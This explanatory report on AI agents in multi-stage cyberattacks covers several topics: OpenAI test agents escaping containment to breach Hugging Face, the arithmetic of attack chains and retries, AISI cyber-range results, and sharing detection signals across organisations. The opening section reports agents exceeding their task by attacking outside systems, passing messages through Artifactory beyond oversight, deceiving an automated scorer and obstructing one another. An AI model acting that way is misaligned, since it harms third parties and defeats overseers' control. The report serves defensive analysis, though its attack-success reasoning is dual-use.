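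The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is the hardest to defend, because the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. Stopping the run would have given OpenAI two weeks to investigate before agents reached Hugging Face. The response on 5 July was much stronger, but it treated the problem as compromised software. OpenAI closed the flaw the agents had used, withdrew the login they had shared and reported the flaw to JFrog. It then gave the same kind of agents the same kind of task, and they found another way out less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its significance.

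Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI system that sorts security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement.

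OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. It did not suspect its agents until it investigated the alert of 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the storage account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first obtained Hugging Face's own credentials.

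OpenAI now uses AI to monitor its models' reasoning during tests. It estimates, with hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But an alert only helps if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff did not. OpenAI has also set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This addresses the June failure more directly than better detection does.

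OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Axios also noted that Anthropic and Meta had since reported real-world hacks by their own models during testing. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law, and how the incident differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

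### What criminals could repeat

The agents had to get out of OpenAI's environment before they could attack anyone else. A criminal would not need this step, because their agents would start with internet access. The rest of the chain relied on leaked user credentials, an application open to anyone and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, all of which criminals already look for.

The reduced safeguards matter less for criminal attacks than they first appear to. OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. But that experiment measured how often a model goes beyond a task it has permission to do, and a criminal would ask for the attack outright. Filters that block harmful cyber requests are therefore more relevant, and OpenAI says its filters would have flagged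 the agents' work on ExploitGym. Criminals can avoid a company's filters by running a downloadable model themselves, but such models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

It is unclear how much the attack depended on the unreleased model, which carried out most of it. One GPT-5.6 agent also ran code on a Hugging Face server, but only by reproducing a technique the unreleased model had already used. This suggests that a public model could repeat an attack once somebody had found a way in, which is easier than finding one.

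Few criminals could launch tens of thousands of agents at once. Large numbers helped because most attempts failed. Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune, wrote that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Yet a single agent found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers, and others then copied it. METR could not determine how much cooperation helped the agents overall, since they also misled and obstructed one another. Several hundred agents, the number used in the PaperCut attacks, may therefore be enough for a chain like this one, especially if the attacker has more than a few days. OpenAI had METR withhold the agents' exact budgets, so outsiders cannot work out what a similar attack would cost.

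The choice of target is the biggest difference, and it probably made the attack less harmful. Hugging Face distributes models and code to many developers, so a criminal with the same access might have tried to attack them too, turning the break-in into a fan-out. The agents altered one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed the change for adoption, but the proposal was withdrawn before it took effect. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages, though Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that this does not show the intruder was unable to alter a package.

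Criminals would also have more reason to stay hidden. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer but rarely considered whether people would notice them, so Hugging Face may have caught them sooner than it would catch a careful criminal. They also held back from some tactics that criminals routinely use. When one agent found a way to send email from the Modal customer's application, it asked on the message board whether to email a researcher for access to a private dataset. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea.

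## How automation changes the odds of completing a long chain

The agents that attacked Hugging Face completed the chain even though most of their actions failed. A failed action rarely ended the attack, because the same agent or another one could try again. Whether automation makes long attacks more likely to succeed depends on how often each step works and on what the attacker can do when a step fails.

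### The product rule

If every step has to succeed, the chance of completing a chain is the product of the chances of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(chain) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step n, given all earlier steps)

If each of n steps has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance of completing the whole chain is pⁿ. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 0.99 each, they give about 90%. The table applies the same arithmetic to other lengths, using invented chances.

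| Chance per step | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 0.9 | 90% | 73% | 35% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 72% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

Each route to the insurer's customer records has three steps, while a simulated attack that the British government uses to test AI models has 32.

The probability of completing a chain is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. An intruder who controls an insurer's IT service provider has credentials for the insurer's network, so the next step may be easy. The same step would be hard for an attacker without those credentials, and using that lower probability in the product would make the chain look much less likely than it is.

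*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the rule to AI agents, measuring the length of a task in minutes of human work instead of steps. If an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks about a third of an hour long, and 99% of tasks about one-seventieth of an hour long. Ord was explaining measurements from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the tasks models of the time could complete with 80% reliability were only a quarter to a sixth as long as those they could complete with 50% reliability.

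Ord has since come to think that agents' failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. If so, long attacks would be more feasible than a fixed failure rate implies. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the measurements can't show whether he is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that agents have a 90% chance of passing each step on half of all tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. Overall, they pass the first step 70% of the time. By the tenth step, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so agents pass about 90% of the time, although no task has become easier.

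Zhao also found that a model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task. The test was a chain of simple calculations, each using the previous result. In the first experiment, a small open model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task ended there, but in only 72% when the task continued to step 48. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. An agent deep in an attack also has to keep track of a growing record of machines, credentials and failed attempts, so multiplying success rates measured on isolated steps may overstate its chances, although arithmetic by small models is very different from an intrusion by the best ones.

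### Retries

An attacker who has a 50% chance of success per try and gets one try at each step completes ten steps about 0.1% of the time. If the attacker gets three independent tries at each step, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 12.5% of the time. The chance of passing each step rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all ten rises to about 26%. With seven tries per step, the chance of completing all ten would be about 92%.

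These figures assume that the attacker keeps what earlier steps gained. With a 0.5 chance of success at each step, an attacker who could resume from the last completed step would need 20 tries on average to complete ten steps, compared with 2,046 for one who had to start again from the first step after every failure. A working credential or a foothold on a server lets the attacker resume, which is one reason to remove an intruder's access even when the intruder has achieved little so far.

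Real retries are not independent, because whatever made the first try fail is often still there for the second. If a server doesn't have the flaw an agent is looking for, repeating the attempt won't help. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of being impossible for a particular agent, and the agent passes any other step on 71% of tries. Its average chance of passing a step on a single try is still about 50%. With three tries at each step, however, it has only about a 2% chance of completing ten steps, compared with 26% if retries were independent, and even unlimited tries would leave that chance below 3%.

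An agent that succeeds or fails at a task tends to do the same when it tries again. Zhao reports, from another analysis of METR's data, that when the same model attempted the same task several times, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened about 60% of the time. Several hundred agents repeating one idea may therefore achieve little more than a few, although the agents at Hugging Face could also copy whichever attempt had worked. An attacker can reduce the problem by changing the approach, the instructions or the model between tries.

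Each failed try can also alert a defender. Suppose that a try succeeds with chance p, that a failed try gets the attacker caught and removed with chance d, and that otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of getting past the step is then:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each try has a 0.5 chance of success and defenders catch 5% of failures, an attacker who can retry until caught completes ten steps about 61% of the time. If defenders catch 20% of failures, this falls to about 16%. An agent with a 0.9 chance per try would still succeed about 80% of the time against those better defenders, because it would need fewer retries and give them fewer failures to catch. Speed does not make up for low reliability, as Storm-0940's failed password guessing before the ConnectWise attack showed.

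### Many targets and the race against defenders

An attacker who doesn't mind which organisation gets robbed can also try many at once. If each attack succeeds with chance P and there are N independent targets, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − P)ᴺ

The ten-step attack that works 0.1% of the time has about a 9% chance of succeeding at least once against 100 targets and about a 62% chance against 1,000. If the chance of success is 26% per target, ten targets are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success. Attacks on targets that run the same software or face the same agent tend to succeed or fail together. This makes the result less predictable but doesn't change the expected number of successes, which is the number of targets multiplied by the chance of success against each (N × P).

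Making many attempts in parallel helps much less against a particular victim. Someone who wants one insurer's customer records gains nothing from breaking into a thousand other insurers, unless one of them provides a way into the target. Parallel attempts therefore suit criminals who will take any payment data or ransom better than spies with specific targets.

A faster attack gives defenders less time to detect it. Suppose defenders catch half of the remaining intruders in a network every 24 hours. A chain that takes 24 hours then has a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed, while the same chain done in six hours has an 84% chance. The benefit of speed depends on how defenders detect the attack. If people work through a queue of alerts, a fast attack may be over before they get to it. But an automatic defence that reacts to particular actions is just as likely to stop a fast attacker as a slow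 one.

The PaperCut agents took as little as five minutes to get full control of a network, which was probably too quick for any response that needed a meeting. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were slower, and the company locked them out while the attack was still under way.

Defenders can automate too, but attackers may find it easier. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At that time, attacks had not risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Two months later the centre reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. It said AI had increased attackers' speed, scale and persistence and lowered their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked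 rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Greater persistence means more retries, and greater scale means more targets. These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, which suggests that the gain came from trying known methods more often and at lower cost.

### Agents on long simulated attacks

The best measurements of whole attacks come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In its best-known range, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

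In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the chain, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Models were still completing more steps as they approached that limit, so AISI expected them to get further with larger budgets.

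AISI soon tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, which it finished in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and, according to The Decoder, also averaged about 22 steps.

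AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has many of the protections that security experts recommend and is divided into three parts, each with its own directory of accounts and permissions. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no credentials, and had to gain administrative control of the research part.

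On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

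| Range | Model | Runs finished | Average steps | Compute or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | About 22 of 32 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given | Up to 100 million tokens |
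| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No fixed steps | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | No fixed steps | Median 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | No fixed steps | Median 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens, $168 |

The product rule gives a rough idea of how reliable the models were on each step. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, finishing three times in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and finishing six times in ten would require about 98.4%. These rates count a step as a success even if the model had to retry it. But the steps were probably not equally hard. If they were, the April version's seven failed attempts should have completed about 12 steps on average. They completed about 18,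 so most of the failures seem to have happened at a few difficult steps later in the chain.

Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes three out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the improvement from three to six could be due to chance. The Zero Energy results are much more certain, although 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true rate as low as about 78%.

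The two Astra models differ more clearly in speed than in reliability. Both get a perfect score on a range where nobody is looking for the intruder. But if defenders caught half of all remaining intruders every 24 hours, which is an invented rate, an attack of GPT-6 Astra's median length would go unnoticed about 29% of the time, and one of GPT-6.2 Astra's median length about 64% of the time.

The software around a model also affects whether it completes an attack. The American contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. A cheap harness, the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A ranking of models alone can therefore understate what an attacker with good tools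 could do with the weaker ones.

These results make one finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. In February, the report concluded from the research it reviewed that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, partly because they failed to recover from simple errors. Two months later a model finished a 32-step attack, in July agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, and by December two models had beaten a well-protected network in every attempt. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in Zero Energy the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, and it suggests that the models could recover from errors.

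The report's caution about controlled tests has held up better. It noted that most evaluations measured isolated skills, and that success in a controlled setting is only limited evidence of how real attacks would go. The ranges address the first problem but only part of the second.

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones range has no active defenders, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. In the retry formula, the chance of getting caught after a failure is therefore zero, so a persistent model can eventually pass any step it is capable of passing. This makes the range a good test of what a model can do but a poor test of how often it would avoid getting caught. AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The range also leaves out gaining initial access to the network, a step at which real attackers can fail.

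Zero Energy has automatic protection on its computers but still no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove an intruder. Zorz lists further limits that AISI acknowledged. AISI turned off one Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked the latest updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards against harmful cyber work, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

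Other differences may have made the range harder than a real network. It had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which give attackers openings in real companies. It also had no cloud login service, which most organisations now depend on. AISI noted that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It is therefore hard to say whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do better or worse against a typical company, though a competent response team would lower its chances.

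None of the three ranges contains a second organisation. Zero Energy comes closest because it has three separate directories, and control of one does not automatically give control of the others, but a single company owns them all. In the insurance case, an attacker who has entered the software supplier must work out which customers receive its updates, then operate inside an unfamiliar network that other people run under different rules. A range could simulate this with two or three companies that trust one another in limited ways. Until somebody builds one, the best evidence on attacks that cross between organisations is real incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

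These omissions affect the level of success more than the direction of change. AISI also tests models on short, self-contained tasks and estimates the length of task that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours, every time, on a token budget that AISI had deliberately kept small, so those tasks can't show how much better the next models are.

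### Why the same gain matters more in a long chain

Suppose a new model raises the chance of success at each step from 0.9 to 0.99. For single-step misuse, such as writing one convincing fraudulent email, the chance of success rises by a tenth. For a ten-step chain, it rises from 35% to 90%, a factor of 2.6. For a 32-step chain, it rises from 3% to 72%, a factor of about 21. In general, if an improvement multiplies the chance of success at every step by g, it multiplies the chance of completing n steps by gⁿ.

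The two versions of Mythos Preview illustrate the same effect, if the difference between them was not luck. A person using the model for a single step would hardly notice the success rate per step rising from 96.3% to 98.4%, but over 32 steps that rise doubles the chance of finishing. Testers could easily miss it too, because they would need about 900 trials of each model to detect it reliably from one step alone. A model could therefore look almost unchanged in tests of separate skills and still be much more dangerous in a long attack.

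Most of this growth happens while the failure rate per step is falling from well above one in n to well below it. Before that, even an improved attacker almost always fails to complete the chain. Afterwards, the attacker already completes most chains, so further improvement adds little. Ten-step chains benefit most as the chance of success per step rises through about 0.9, and 32-step chains as it rises through about 0.97. The best models of spring 2026 seem to have been in that range on The Last Ones.

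Single-step misuse can still grow faster in total. AI can make fraudulent emails so cheap to produce that criminals send a thousand times as many. The product rule does not account for that increase, and the comparison here covers only the probability of success, one of the three factors in risk.

The large multiples also depend on every step improving together, which need not happen. If nine steps of a chain succeed 99% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time, the attacker completes the chain about 9% of the time. Making the nine steps perfect would raise this only to 10%. In a chain that crosses organisations, the hard step may be one where better AI helps little, such as getting a partner to grant access it normally gives only in person. Defenders can therefore put their strongest protection at one step the attacker cannot avoid.

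## Why no single organisation sees the whole attack

Each step of a chain leaves traces with the organisation that runs the system involved. Anyone there who notices a small anomaly has to decide whether it is part of a larger attack, usually without knowing what the other organisations have noticed.

### What each organisation can see

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, a website chatbot supplied by the American company Salesloft. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The attackers had got into Salesloft's code repositories months earlier, according to TechTarget's *Salesloft Drift breach update and timeline*. They used stolen Drift tokens to sign in to customers' Salesforce accounts and an automated script to copy the data. This was an ordinary fan-out from one supplier to many customers, with no sign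 of AI agents.

One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline. On 9 August someone tested an access token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, and the test failed. On 12 August someone at the same internet address signed in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account as Drift. On 17 August the attacker returned from a different address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the copying job to hide it. Cloudflare did not learn of the attack until Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August.

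Cloudflare might have caught the attack earlier, but a failed token test is weak evidence on its own, and the sign-ins used a genuine credential for an application Cloudflare had approved. Salesloft was better placed to notice the break-in at its repositories, and Salesforce was better placed to notice one application behaving oddly in many customers' accounts. Traffic between two outside services doesn't pass through the customer's own network, and Cloudflare warns that logs of it can be hard to capture.

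A hosting company has a narrower view. In the attack on Hugging Face, Modal was involved only through one customer's application. An AI company sees what an attacker asks its model to do. If the attacker asks for a malicious file and uses it elsewhere, the AI company may never learn what happened. If an agent carries out the attack, the company also sees the results of the agent's commands, but it doesn't see what people later do with the stolen data.

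Evidence of an attack is often divided between organisations. eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, a summary of Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party.

### What pooling weak signs is worth

Suppose that on one day in 1,000, an attacker is using the invented insurer's IT service provider to get into the insurer's network. Three companies could each see one sign of the attack. The login service could see a technician sign in from an unfamiliar place. The provider could see the technician's account open the settings of clients it doesn't normally handle. The insurer could see the provider's credentials being used on a server that technicians rarely touch. Each sign appears on 50% of attack days and 10% of ordinary days, so it is five times as likely on an attack day.

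Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of an attack after the signs = odds before × likelihood ratio of each sign

The odds of an attack before any sign are 1 to 999. One sign raises them to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%. Three independent signs multiply the odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which gives 125 to 999, or about 11%. Independent here means that, whether or not there is an attack, seeing one sign makes the others no more likely.

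The table shows what to expect over 1,000 days, of which one is an attack day. It includes further signs of the same strength.

| Signs seen together | Attack days with all of them | Ordinary days with all of them | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 76% |

An 11% chance is far from proof, but it is enough to justify phoning the technician. Waiting for all three signs would miss seven in eight attack days. It is better to investigate whenever at least two appear, which catches half of the attack days and raises about 28 false alarms in 1,000 days. The insurer could also catch half by investigating whenever its own sign appears, but that would raise about 100 false alarms over the same period.

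Pooling matters less if one organisation has a strong sign. A single sign that is 125 times more likely during an attack than otherwise also raises the probability of an attack to 11%. Decoy credentials, which no real employee has a reason to use, can provide signs at least that strong, and the insurer can set them up without anyone's cooperation.

### When the signs are not independent

Combining signs provides less evidence of an attack when one innocent event can cause them all. Suppose the provider does emergency maintenance on 1% of days, which always produces all three signs. Each sign still appears on 10% of ordinary days, so each by itself is as strong evidence as before. But all three now appear together on about 11 ordinary days in 1,000 instead of one. When they do, the chance of an attack is about 1.2% instead of 11%.

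The provider could fix this by telling the insurer when it is doing maintenance. On a day without maintenance, the three signs together would mean about a 14% chance of an attack. Information about harmless events can therefore be as useful as an alert, although companies have less reason to think of sharing it.

Organisations that rely on the same source of information can also make the same mistake. On 5 December 2026 the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's term for AI, listed about 100 internet addresses linked to recent attacks. The FBI warned that harmless services may since have taken over such addresses, and advised checking them before blocking. If three companies each get a visit from the same outdated address on the list, the three matches are not independent evidence of an attack, because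 they all depend on the same outdated entry.

### Cancelling a stolen credential

Noticing a theft is not enough to stop it if another organisation has to cancel the credential. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August 2025. This shut the attackers out of Cloudflare's Salesforce account three days after they had taken the data and three days before Cloudflare knew they had been there.

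The stolen data also included passwords and keys that some customers had pasted into their support requests. Google found that the attackers searched what they stole for such secrets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own tokens in the data and replaced them. It could not cancel credentials for other companies' services, which only the customers or those companies could do. Cloudflare formally notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

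In its first notice, Salesloft urged customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would invalidate the old tokens, but did not tell them that attackers had stolen those tokens (Krebs, 2025). Google later warned that the attackers had also taken valid tokens for hundreds of other online services that customers could connect to Salesloft, so a customer who had followed the first notice would still have been exposed through those services.

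Owners often leave a credential working even after it has leaked publicly, partly because replacing it can break programs that depend on it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found that 64% of the leaked credentials the company had found to be valid in 2022 still worked four years later. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but attackers do use old credentials. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditor, describes an attacker with little skill who broke into several devices in February 2026 using passwords stolen in past incidents.

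The FBI recommends that systems cancel compromised credentials automatically and that staff review the decision afterwards. This should work well inside one company. When another company issued the credentials, it has to be told about the theft and needs a way to check the report, since an attacker could send false ones to lock out real users. A request to cancel credentials can also reveal a connection that neither side suspected, as it did for OpenAI and Hugging Face.

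### How long intrusions go unnoticed

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers the intrusions that the Google-owned security company investigated in 2025. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the remaining 14%, usually to demand money. In ransomware cases, victims most often found out from the attacker (44%).

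Victims tend to learn of an intrusion later when outsiders tell them than when they detect it themselves. According to longform.social, Mandiant's median time to detection was 25 days when outsiders raised the alarm and nine when the victim did. The gap doesn't prove that outsiders are slow to pass on what they know, because the intrusions that victims miss are probably harder to detect and would last longer even if every warning were immediate.

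IBM's yearly study gives much longer times. The 602 breached organisations it covered took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM reports means, which a few very long intrusions can raise, and it studied different organisations. Breaches that came through the supply chain took 258 days in total, according to Cycode, compared with 247 for all breaches. The difference is only about 4%, so these figures provide little evidence that attacks through suppliers take much longer to resolve.

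Late warnings are also harder to check. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers a hidden way back in, lasted 393 days on average, while companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. If a partner reports a stolen credential after a year, the records of its first use may no longer exist.

Some attacks move too fast for one company to warn another. Criminal groups that specialise in breaking in often pass their access to another group, and the median time for this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's cases predate most of the attacks run by agents. The main PaperCut campaign was over in less than a day and a half, so a warning after nine days would have come too late to prevent any break-ins.

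### Matching alerts across organisations

Researchers have worked on combining alerts for decades, and *Alert Correlation Algorithms* (2018) surveys work that is largely about linking alerts into an attack. One approach records, for each alert, what the attacker needs beforehand and what the attacker gains. If an alert about a stolen password precedes a login that needed that password, the software links the two. In principle, this suits serial chains well, because what the attacker gains at each organisation is what they need at the next.

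Connecting separate systems requires a way to exchange alerts and a common format for them. Without a common format, one company's "unusual login" may not mean the same as another's. *Preventing Coordinated Attacks Via Distributed Alert Exchange* (2008) belongs to a line of work in which each system publishes its alerts and receives the kinds it requests, without a central authority collecting them all.

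Sharing data between companies raises privacy problems that sharing it between departments doesn't. Dara and Muralidhara (2016) argue in *Privacy Preserving Architectures for Collaborative Intrusion Detection* that organisations need one another's information to detect modern attacks, but that privacy concerns remain a major obstacle. They look to cryptography for a solution. One well-known technique, private set intersection, lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. The insurer and its provider could use it to compare suspicious addresses without exposing their staff's normal activity.

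Exact matching fails if the attacker changes whatever the companies are comparing. The Drift attacker switched addresses just before taking Cloudflare's data, and agents can make such changes easily. A stolen credential is harder to change because the attacker needs it to get in. Comparing protected fingerprints of suspicious credentials could therefore be more useful than comparing addresses. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) advises companies to watch for unusual behaviour, such as suspicious use of the tokens that connect online services, instead of relying on fixed lists. But behaviour is difficult to match across companies because what is unusual at one may be normal at another.

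### Sharing arrangements and their obstacles

Companies share threat information through industry groups, security vendors and governments, and AI companies have begun to take part. According to theCUBE Research, Anthropic's Glasswing initiative brings AI companies together with security vendors and infrastructure operators, partly to improve information sharing.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack or ways to defend against one. It limits their liability, exempts what they share from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, according to Inside Privacy. But the law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, initially only until the end of January, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?*.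 It has since lapsed again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The current extension of the cyber threat-sharing law runs only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want its protections to last until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

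The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private exchange of threat information "may collapse" without the law. That seems too strong, since American banks set up a centre for sharing such information in 1999, long before the law. More likely, lawyers would have to examine each exchange, which would take time that defenders often don't have.

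Renewing the law would leave other obstacles in place. Sharing is voluntary, and a company that reports a break-in may lose customers or face lawsuits over the break-in itself. Mandatory reporting forces some disclosure, but often to a regulator instead of the next victim. Attack logs can also contain working credentials, so sharing them is risky. Hugging Face analysed its logs with a model on its own computers and cited as a benefit that no credentials left the company.

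Companies also find it hard to share the information that would help most. An address or malicious file from a confirmed attack is easy to describe and clearly concerns a threat. In the insurance example, however, the useful information is that a named technician, who is almost certainly innocent, did something slightly odd. The company may not be confident that the law protects sharing this. The insurer and its provider could agree in their contract which unusual actions to report to each other, and how quickly.

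### More organisations, more chances to notice

An attacker who goes through three organisations has to avoid detection at all of them. If each has an independent 30% chance of noticing the attack, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. By this reasoning, a long chain should be easier to catch than an attack on one company.

A fan-out attack gives defenders many chances to detect it, and one careful customer can be enough to alert the rest. In the SolarWinds attack, thousands of customers and several government agencies missed the altered updates, which had been going out since the spring of 2020. That December, the security company FireEye traced a break-in at its own network to the updates, and its warning alerted everyone else.

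But an alarm at one organisation protects another only if the warning arrives in time. Suppose the insurer has a 30% chance of catching the intruder itself, and the two other companies each have the same chance of noticing. If their warnings reach the insurer in time 20% of the time when at least one of them notices, its chance of stopping the attack rises only from 30% to 37%. If that figure is 80%, its chance rises to 59%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that extra organisations can help defenders considerably if their warnings usually arrive in time, and very little otherwise.

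Mandiant's figures are also mixed. Outsiders alerted about a third of the victims, which is a benefit, but by then the median victim in this group had already had an intruder for more than three weeks.

### The AI company's view of a campaign

An AI company whose model an attacker uses can see many victims at once, which none of the victims can. Anthropic could connect GTG-1002's attacks because the group used Claude for all of them. Anthropic finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so it can potentially warn organisations that have not noticed the attack. In a parallel campaign, where the victims may have no dealings with one another, the AI company may be the only organisation that can connect the evidence before the attack is over.

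Attackers can keep any one AI company from seeing the whole attack by dividing the work among several companies' models. The attacker in GAO's February 2026 example used multiple commercial AI services, so each provider could have seen only its own part. AI companies could compare suspicious accounts, but they are competitors, and their customers expect them to keep conversations private.

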